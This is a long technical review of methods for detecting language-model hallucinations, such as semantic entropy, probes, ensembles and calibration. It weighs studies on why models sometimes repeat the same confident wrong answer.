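A third approach needs only one answer at the time of use. Researchers first measure semantic entropy by repeated sampling on a set of training questions. They then train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether the entropy is high or low. This training does not require knowing the correct answers. Such probes have transferred to unfamiliar kinds of questions better than probes trained directly on whether the model's answers were right. But because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, its training does not teach it to flag a wrong answer that the model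 repeats every time.

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues train probes to predict whether statements in long texts are true. From a single sample, these probes perform about as well as compute-heavy methods that use many samples. This is further reason to doubt that Farquhar and colleagues' simple classifier extracted all the available information from a model's internal state. It is unclear how well such probes work on new kinds of text, and McCabe and colleagues cite research suggesting that signals of truthfulness inside a model do not generalise easily. Probes of either kind also require white-box access.

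### High scores for correct answers

All these scores measure how much a model's answers vary, but correct answers can vary too. If someone asks a model ten times to name a chemical element and it names a different one each time, the semantic entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples, even though every answer is right. McCabe and colleagues built a set of 131 questions with many acceptable answers, including one with 722.

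Ambiguous questions, such as the one about the Harry Potter film, cause the same problem. A model that alternates evenly between two right dates gets the same score as one that alternates between a right answer and a wrong one.

Mistakes in grouping can also raise the score. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 2 answered a question about when BSkyB launched its digital television service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". All were correct, but the method put the years and the full dates in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation. Naive entropy did not make this mistake because the sentences were very similar.

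A grouping error can change the score considerably. If the group of six in the 6-3-1 example is wrongly split into two groups of three, the entropy rises from 1.30 to 1.90 bits. If the groups of six and three are wrongly merged instead, the entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.47 bits.

Such errors are probably common. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Putting ten equivalent answers into one group takes nine comparisons. If each comparison were correct 92.7% of the time and errors were independent, about half of these groups would contain at least one error. Farquhar and colleagues later used GPT-3.5 for the comparisons in their question-answering tests because its judgements agreed well with human raters' judgements.

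Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group can also make the groups depend on the order in which the answers arrive. This method assumes that if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. Lin and colleagues note that an entailment model's judgements do not always follow this rule.

### Errors in the labels

Calculating an AUROC also requires knowing which answers are right. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score against a reference answer was above 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

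This rule can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "1 October 1989" shares two of its three words and scores 0.67, so it counts as correct. If the reference is "Paris", the right answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, so it counts as wrong. Kuhn and colleagues got similar results with other matching rules, including exact matching, but the reference answers to their trivia questions were very short. Farquhar and colleagues found that word overlap failed for full sentences, so they used GPT-4 as the judge.

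A language model that judges answers also makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and human checks found about 95% of its verdicts correct. Random labelling errors make every method look worse. If half the answers are wrong and 5% of the labels are reversed at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.77. Systematic errors are more serious because they can favour one method over another. For example, a rule that marks long answers wrong makes any doubt score that rises with length look better.

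Semantic entropy beat naive entropy both when Kuhn and colleagues graded answers by word overlap and when Farquhar and colleagues graded them with GPT-4. Its advantage over comparing the words in the samples is less certain. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat the average word overlap between samples on TriviaQA, and on CoQA with larger models. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine combinations of model and dataset, using GPT-3.5 to grade the answers. Semantic entropy did better in five, word overlap in three, and they tied in one.

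Lin and colleagues also used different models, different sampling settings and a different measure of success, so better labels may not be the only reason for the weaker result. Their closest match to the original experiment used a smaller OPT model. In that test, accuracy averaged over all shares of questions answered was still clearly higher for semantic entropy on TriviaQA (51.1% against 45.7%), but slightly higher for word overlap on CoQA (71.5% against 70.8%).

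## What is lost in theory when one model's samples replace an ensemble?

The entropy formula for ensembles splits total uncertainty into the members' average entropy and the disagreement between members. With only one member, the total equals that member's own entropy, so the disagreement is always zero, whether or not other models would agree. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) describes the disagreement as "structurally" zero.

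Repeated sampling estimates the model's own entropy, and extra samples only make that estimate more precise. In the ensemble of four where two members always answer A and two always answer B, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between members. Sampling only a member that always answers A gives an entropy of zero, however many samples are drawn, and so misses that disagreement.

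If two members instead give A 90% and two give B 90%, samples from one member can reveal 0.47 bits of the ensemble's 1 bit of entropy, but not the 0.53 bits that come from disagreement between members. Ten samples from one member all agree about 35% of the time. Nothing is lost if all four members give each answer 50%, because each member has the full 1 bit of entropy.

For a member picked at random, the expected loss in entropy equals the disagreement. But a particular member can be more uncertain than the ensemble. If one of four members gives answers A and B 50% each and the other three give A 100%, that member's entropy is 1 bit and the ensemble's is 0.54 bits.

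*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) gives an example from programming. The task was to go backwards through a list of numbers until every number from 1 to k had turned up, in as few steps as possible. The model Qwen3-8B wrote three programs, all of which instead counted the numbers between 1 and k. Since the programs behaved identically, their semantic entropy was zero.

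### A single model may already average over hypotheses

The best argument for sampling is that a large language model resembles a whole ensemble more than one member. Suppose a learner has several hypotheses h and gives each a weight w(h) according to how well it fits the evidence. The learner's prediction is then

p(y) = Σ w(h) p(y | h)

This has the same form as an ensemble's averaged prediction. If a model trained on a vast corpus approximates such an average, its entropy already includes the disagreement among the hypotheses, so sampling that single network would reveal the total uncertainty.

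The clearest case is the birthday of an obscure person. There are 365 hypotheses, and each puts all its probability on a different date. A model that averages over them evenly has an entropy of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and its samples scatter across the year. An ensemble of four members, each putting all its probability on a different date, would have an entropy of only 2 bits.

Training rewards a model for spreading its probability in this way. Language models first learn by minimising log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the text that actually followed. A model that puts all its probability on one date has an infinite loss whenever the text gives another. If it can't predict the date, it gets the lowest average loss, 8.5 bits, by spreading its probability evenly.

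Averaging doesn't help with the capital of Australia if nearly all the weight is on the hypothesis that it is Sydney.

### When sampling frequencies match accuracy

If the spread of a model's samples reflects what it doesn't know, answers given in 70% of its samples should be right about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this in over 650 experiments. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the samples with how often that answer was right.

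The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and others had gone through post-training, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The questions came from two maths collections and two factual ones. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with step-by-step reasoning.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

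Nakkiran and colleagues explain this result through the training loss. Suppose that, on a group of questions with two possible answers, a model assigns its preferred answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 1.004 bits. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.971 bits, so a model that has minimised its loss should already assign 60%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

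The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but not for a long calculation, where the answer depends on reasoning the model has yet to write.

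To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five sizes of the base model Qwen2.5. Each add-on predicted the distribution of the model's own answers, whether right or wrong, from the maths question alone. Models whose answers were easier for the add-on to predict were also better calibrated.

Post-training often made calibration worse, usually by making models overconfident. The clearest evidence comes from three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example replies, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third, also trained on people's or models' preferences between replies, was much worse. Preference training does not use log loss on the right answer, so the argument for calibration does not apply to it.

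Reasoning had a less uniform effect. Base models became underconfident on maths when they reasoned. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but were overconfident on harder, competition-style problems. The same agreement rate can therefore correspond to quite different levels of accuracy.

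These results support the averaging argument for base models that give short answers. Perfect calibration would also limit confident errors, since only 5% of the answers with 95% agreement would be wrong. But the argument is weakest for the chatbots that people use, because they have gone through post-training and many of them reason before answering.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that agreement can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave its preferred answer 60% probability on every question, and was right on 60% of them, would be perfectly calibrated. But its agreement rate would have an AUROC of 0.5, because right and wrong answers would get the same score.

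### Ignorance and ambiguity can look the same

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor that gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The predictor may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to distinguish coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails, and so predict the average. It can be well calibrated in both cases, but it lacks knowledge only in the second.

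Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, turn this into a general result. Let p* be the true distribution over acceptable answers and p the model's distribution. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p*(y) log₂ p(y) = H(p*) + Σ p*(y) log₂ (p*(y)/p(y))

The first part is the ambiguity of the question. The second is the gap between the model and the truth, which the paper calls epistemic uncertainty.

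One of their questions is to name a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimate from counts in Wikipedia that the true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that answers in these proportions has an entropy of 0.91 bits and a gap of zero. If a different question has only one right answer, and the model gives that answer a probability of 33% and a wrong answer 67%, the entropy is still 0.91 bits, but the gap is −log₂ 0.33, or 1.6 bits.

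No score calculated from p alone can distinguish such cases. The true distribution might equal p, which makes the gap zero. It might also put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under p. With K possible answers, p gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the gap is at least log₂ K.

The problem mostly disappears when a question has exactly one right answer, because the gap is then −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. If the entropy is high, no answer has a high probability, so the gap must be large. Low entropy is weaker evidence that the gap is small, because the model may be certain of something false. Tomov and colleagues show that such cases must be rare if the model's average loss is low. This explains why semantic entropy works well on trivia and why it can miss a confident wrong answer like Sydney.

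An ensemble has the same difficulty with ambiguity. Suppose four members are each certain of a different answer. Their disagreement is 2 bits, the maximum for four members. If the four answers are equally correct, the ensemble's average matches the truth exactly, and the gap is zero. So researchers did not give up the ability to separate ignorance from ambiguity when they replaced ensembles with samples.

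Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how ambiguity affects error detection. One of their ambiguous questions is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers. Errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar whether entropy was low or high.

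Semantic entropy was also poor at recognising ambiguous questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.54 on AmbigQA, a collection of Google queries with several possible readings. A classifier that used the model's internal state reached 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction, even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. But the classifier, which is the better source of that information, requires white-box access.

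### Showing the model its earlier answers

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to separate ignorance from ambiguity. Their method repeats a question and includes the model's earlier answers in the prompt, as Sharma and David (2025) explain in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. If the model has learned that several answers are right, adding one of them to the prompt should not change its next answer much, but if it is guessing, the earlier answer may influence the next.

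The score is the mutual information between successive answers. For two answers, it is

I = Σ q(y₁, y₂) log₂ [q(y₁, y₂) / (q(y₁) q(y₂))]

where q(y₁, y₂) is the probability of getting y₁ first and y₂ second, and q(y₁) and q(y₂) are the overall probabilities of each.

Suppose a model alternates evenly between the two correct release dates of the Harry Potter film, whatever date the prompt shows. Each of the four possible pairs has a probability of 1/4, and I is 0. Suppose another model alternates between a right date and a wrong one, but repeats the date in its prompt 90% of the time. The two matching pairs have a probability of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each, so

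I = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Plain sampling would give both models an entropy of 1 bit. The 0.53 bits equal the disagreement in the ensemble where half the members give A 90% and half give B 90%, because the formula is the same. Each version of the prompt takes the place of an ensemble member, and the method measures how much the versions disagree.

In practice, the probabilities come from a limited number of samples. Kang and colleagues write the estimate as a sum over the distinct sets of answers that appeared, with small constants added to the numerator and denominator to allow for unseen sets.

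The method can remove false alarms, but it can't detect a confident error, because mutual information is never greater than the entropy of the first answer. If a model always answers Sydney, its prompt never contains any other answer, so its score is 0.

Tomov and colleagues tested the method on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested semantic entropy and the disagreement among three different models. The table shows the probability that a score correctly ranks two questions by how far the model is from the truth, where 0.5 is chance. MAQA* and AmbigQA* contain ambiguous questions for which the team estimated the true distributions from Wikipedia.

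| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Showing earlier answers | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Showing a model earlier answers was designed for ambiguous questions, but it worked no better on them than semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues think the method's assumptions about how models respond to misleading context are unrealistic. A model might repeat an answer it was shown for reasons other than ignorance, or stick to its own answer without good grounds.

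However, their measure is not a measure of hallucination. A model that always answers "Elsa" is right every time, but its gap from the estimated distribution is infinite because it gives "Anna" no probability. This may partly explain why their result is less favourable than the original one. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues reported gains mainly on questions with several right answers and little benefit on ordinary ones.

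The TriviaQA results also fit the findings on calibration. For the three base models, semantic entropy scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.91, close to the ensemble's 0.85. For the post-trained versions, it scored 0.73, 0.76 and 0.84, while the ensemble scored 0.87. The comparison is rough because each set of three models has only one ensemble figure, which probably concerns the gap of their averaged prediction.

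Sharma and David adapted semantic entropy and the repeated-prompting method to computer programs, grouping programs by what they do instead of how they are written. Higher uncertainty correlated with lower correctness, but the strength of the correlation is unclear because they call it strong in their abstract and weak in their list of contributions.

### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues also look at how a first answer affects a second, but they train the model for this. Each training example has a question and two independent answers from the real source, such as two human experts. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Using the first answer to predict the second is a form of "cheating", and it doesn't help a model whose predictions already match the true distribution.

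Let p₁(y) be the probability the model gives to y as a first answer, and p₂(y | y) the probability it gives to y as the second answer after seeing y as the first. The estimated error in p₁(y) is

V(y) = p₁(y) × [p₂(y | y) − p₁(y)]

If a coin is fair and the model has that information, its prediction of heads stays at 50% after one flip lands heads, and V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If the coin always lands the same way up but the model has no information about which way, one flip landing heads raises the prediction from 50% to 100%, and V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The true probability of heads in this second case is either 0 or 1, so the squared error of the 50% prediction is also 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the average squared error whenever the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated.

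Longer answers are scored with the ratio C(y) = p₁(y)/p₂(y | y), which is 1 if the model has no uncertainty about the true probability of y. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that the real source would never give is at most 1 minus the average C. If only those answers count as hallucinations, a system that answers only when C is above 0.95 would therefore hallucinate at most 5% of the time.

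The first test used small pictures that more than 50 people had labelled. Some pictures were hard even for people to recognise. The networks had to predict what share of people would choose each label. A harder version added more labels and scrambled the centre of each picture. The table compares each method's error estimate with the actual squared error.

| Method | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
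|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair training, similar network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its disagreement did not rise. The networks all had much the same difficulty with the scrambled pictures, so even in a proper ensemble, disagreement can miss most of the gaps in what the members have learned.

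In the second test, which used language, Johnson and colleagues trained a small model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". For a digit that the model had not learned, this statement got a C of 0.53, and a statement spelling out "seven" got 0.09. Both are close to the ideal values, since about half of all digits are even and about a tenth are sevens. But "Sure, that's six" got 0.25, although its ideal value is also about 0.1.

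Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Selecting statements by C gave no more hallucinations than grouping samples by meaning. However, C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for some malformed statements it was around 10,000.

The method has not been tested on a large language model answering ordinary questions. It needs pairs of independent answers to the same prompt, which ordinary web text rarely contains, though Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting them for fine-tuning. It also uses the source of the answers as the standard of truth, so if some of the people who supply them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the guarantee does not count "Sydney" as a hallucination.

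### The dispute over labels

Hamidieh and colleagues call the spread of one model's samples aleatoric. *Semantic Energy* (2025) goes further and states that semantic entropy "fails to capture" a model's lack of knowledge. Its example is a model that gives the same wrong answer five times. But Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to find questions whose answers a model doesn't know.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) use the same swapped labels as Hou and colleagues' clarification method. Both call the average entropy within a clarification epistemic, because fixing the interpretation should remove the ambiguity.

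Much of this is only a difference in words. Ten samples have the same entropy whatever anyone calls it, and so the same AUROC.

*Semantic Energy* makes a factual claim that is too broad, because samples reveal missing knowledge in cases like the birthday, though not in cases like Sydney. The reversed labels don't help with Sydney either, because the "epistemic" part is zero whenever the answers under every clarification agree, even if they are all wrong.

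The labels matter when someone uses them to decide which part of the uncertainty to ignore. Suppose five models have not learned a person's birthday, and each spreads its guesses evenly over the year. The disagreement between models is then zero, so a detector that used only this part, which Hamidieh and colleagues call epistemic, would not flag an invented birthday. They avoid this by adding the two parts together.

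The opposite mistake is to treat all spread among the samples as missing knowledge. A chatbot that did this would search for the Harry Potter date when it only needed to ask which country the user meant.

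## How often does a model repeat the same wrong answer?

Repeated errors such as Sydney are common, and they make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models. Tan and colleagues counted them in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that changed from sample to sample, but about as many, and sometimes slightly more, that stayed the same across all sixteen answers.

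### An audit of 265,000 samples

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's samples show high agreement on a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in April 2025. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, or 265,000 in all. Ding then checked whether the most common answer was right.

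The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 mini appears more than once because different groups of students used it for different comparisons.

| Model | Average agreement rate | Most common answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
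| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, answering directly | 80% | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |

An entry is one student's 50 samples for one question. GPT-4.1 had at least 80% agreement on 77% of entries, and its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those. The most common answer was wrong on 52% of all entries, so errors were only slightly less common when agreement was high. About 70% of GPT-4.1's errors therefore had at least 80% agreement, compared with a little under half for GPT-4.1 mini.

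Ding also calculated the rank correlation between agreement and correctness, which is 0 if there is no relationship. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 over the twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation, 0.20 on GPQA Diamond, and 0.31 on AIME, compared with 0.35 and 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini.

These correlations look weaker than they are, because a yes-or-no outcome cannot match a ranking perfectly. If a share p of the answers is right and no two questions have the same agreement rate, then

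correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

This formula gives GPT-4.1 an AUROC of about 0.62 on GPQA Diamond and 0.74 on AIME, and GPT-4.1 mini about 0.70 and 0.85. The true values are somewhat lower because many questions tie at 100% agreement. Low agreement was therefore a poor warning sign for GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice science questions, but a fairly good one for the smaller model on maths problems without answer options.

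Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4.1 mini's share of correct samples by about 7 percentage points on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. The correlation between agreement and correctness also rose, from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.55 to 0.58 on AIME, but the GPQA Diamond increase was only borderline significant and the AIME increase could easily be due to chance.

Many of the errors recurred when different students asked the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a confident error, which Ding defines here as at least 80% agreement with at most 30% of the samples correct. The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors recurred despite at least some changes in wording.

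The audit has several weaknesses. Students may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions they used. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 GPQA questions, using known model versions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had a higher average agreement rate than GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%), although both answered 48% of the questions correctly. Some questions appear ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would make confident errors look more common than they are. The main audit did not cover models trained to reason before answering.

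### Newer models

Only small or indirect tests cover models released in 2026. Ding tested three Claude models on the same 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest of the three, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, which accounted for about three-quarters of all its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement questions, and the correlation between its agreement and correctness was 0.74. Its overall accuracy was also slightly higher, at 63% against 58%, but that is a difference of only about two answers. Ding could not control the temperature and calls the test exploratory.

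Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each type of change, rather than repeating the question unchanged. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8. Nearly half of all the wrong answers stayed exactly the same in every variant.

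Low consistency was still a strong warning of error. The paper's counts give an error rate of 34% for answers with consistency below 0.8 and 6% for answers above it. Most errors nevertheless had high consistency, because about 90% of all answers did. The 2,014 errors are not independent, since each question appears many times in different forms. One of the ten changes made to the questions reversed their meaning, so repeating the original answer was a mistake.

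In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five other reasoning models on questions from the American law school admission test. On a set of 1,037 questions, the strongest models gave the same answer in all five samples about 92% to 95% of the time. Ku concludes that their errors are "deterministic" and that voting cannot correct them.

Ku's own figures show that this is too strong. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of the 1,037 questions, and a vote over five samples corrected 18 of them without introducing a new error. So GPT-5 did not consistently repeat most of its initial errors, although it may well have repeated the ten or so that the vote left uncorrected. None of these studies drew repeated samples from the leading models of late 2026.

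### What detectors pick up

Tan and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy detects repeated errors. Across four models, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because repeated errors have an entropy of about zero, while many right answers have higher entropy because the model sometimes gives a different answer.

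Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that detectors generally measure consistency rather than correctness. They gave 16 older models multiple-choice questions in several forms, for example with the options reordered. They called an answer consistent if the model made the same choice on two randomly chosen forms of the question at least 80% of the time.

One medical question concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy. A benchmark with one trial per question would count these as the same mistake.

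Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detection scores, including one adapted from SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. For each of the twelve combinations, they tested whether the average score differed between right and wrong answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. The difference was significant at the 5% level in six of the twelve tests for correctness and eleven of the twelve for consistency.

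The scores therefore follow consistency more reliably than correctness, but the six significant results suggest that they detect correctness to some extent. The test compares only averages, which Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge may hide some predictive power. The clearest failure was on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, where none of the four scores reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

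### Training a model to predict its own errors

A detector could in principle learn to recognise repeated errors from a model's internal state. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training set to test the models on unfamiliar material.

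Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-out topics. But Yax and colleagues also compared the predictions with output consistency, which they define as

1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. This is 1 if all the probability is on one option, whether or not that option is right.

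On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with actual accuracy. It predicted high accuracy on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. More generally, the further a question was from the training set, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

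The order in which the two abilities developed fits this explanation. The models learned to predict consistency early in training, and that ability carried over to new subjects. They learned to predict accuracy later, and only for questions like those they had seen. Yax and colleagues compare a model predicting accuracy to an observer who has learned which topics the model does well on.

Yax and colleagues suggest that confident errors may be undetectable from a model's internal states, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tan and colleagues' results make this doubtful. Their probes, trained on one set of questions and tested on another, detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79. The difference may lie in the training examples. All the wrong answers in Tan and colleagues' training set were repeated errors, so consistency was of little use and the probes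 had to rely on another signal. Yax and colleagues trained on all kinds of errors, for which consistency is a good guide. Their models were also small and answered without reasoning.

### Confident errors when the model can answer correctly

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found confident errors on questions that the model had already answered correctly, whereas the Sydney example suggests that a model repeats an error because it lacks the right answer. They selected questions that a model got right six times out of six, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. Then they asked each question again with a short passage before it. In one version of the passage, a child wanted help with a school project, and in another, students called Alice and Bob were preparing for a test.

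Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. By these cut-offs, the model was certain of between 10% and 40% of its wrong answers. Of the methods they tested for filtering out hallucinations, the one based on the diversity of samples missed the most.

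The confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error after at least one of the two passages did so after both. Random sets of hallucinations of the same size would have overlapped by about 4%. Certainty was measured by the probability of the first answer token.

The percentages apply only to errors on questions that passed the first test, not to hallucinations in general. The Alice and Bob passage may encourage mistakes, because it describes students who only need a pass mark. But confident errors also occurred with the passage about the child, which contains no such suggestion.

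### Why does a wrong answer repeat?

Farquhar and colleagues, and later Tan and colleagues, suggest that misconceptions in the training text are one cause of repeated errors. The evidence is indirect. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, while errors on a medical benchmark were much more random, as one would expect if models repeat popular myths but guess at obscure medical facts. None of these studies added a misconception to the training text or removed one to see whether the repeated error appeared or disappeared. Simhi and colleagues also found errors that cannot be explained by the model lacking the right answer.

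A second possible cause is a habit of choosing options in certain positions. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA questions in the original order and in two random orders, with 50 samples each time. Shuffling reduced GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. With so few questions, the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, but some of the agreement clearly came from the options' letters rather than their content.

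Ku found no such effect on the law school test. When the options were shuffled, GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on only 5 of 1,037 questions. The two weakest models switched on 25% to 30% of the questions, but even they showed no systematic preference for a letter. All of Ku's models reasoned before answering, while Ding's answered directly, which may explain the difference. A preference for certain option positions also can't explain confident errors on questions without options.

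Reasoning is a third cause, with the best experimental support. Althoubi switched reasoning on while keeping the weights and prompt fixed, so neither different training data nor a fixed preference for certain letters can explain the increase in matching wrong answers.

The fourth candidate is post-training, which Ding suggests may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The audit could not test this because it compared only finished models. Simhi and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training. In one test, about 20% of hallucinations had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. This fits the poorer calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found after post-training. However, it is not a clean test of repeated errors, because Simhi and colleagues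 also changed the prompt format for the instruction-trained models.

Post-training doesn't always produce highly consistent answers. In Ganesh and colleagues' medical test, two post-trained models, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct, were both about 35% accurate. Reordering the options changed Llama2's answer on 61% of the questions, but Llama3's on only 31%.

### The case for agreement as a warning sign

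Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that confident errors are outside its scope, since Farquhar and colleagues offered it only for arbitrary errors. Agreement between sampled answers is also still informative in many of the studies that criticise it. Althoubi found that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 maths problems, and 0.81 to 0.89 on four other benchmarks combined. The lower figure in each range is for a model with reasoning switched on.

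Multiple-choice tests also make agreement look worse than it would with free answers, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Among its right answers, the known share is K/a. A perfect doubt score would rank all of these above the wrong answers, but could do no better than chance on the lucky guesses. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

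K/a + ½(1 − K/a)

Althoubi applies this formula to Gemma-3-12B, which answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond correctly, where guessing alone would get 25%. This gives a K of 0.18, which means more than half of the right answers were lucky guesses, and an AUROC ceiling of 0.735. The observed AUROC of 0.605 is therefore better than it looks. For GPT-4.1 in Ding's audit, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 0.82, well above the estimated AUROC of 0.62, so lucky guesses explain only part of the weak result.

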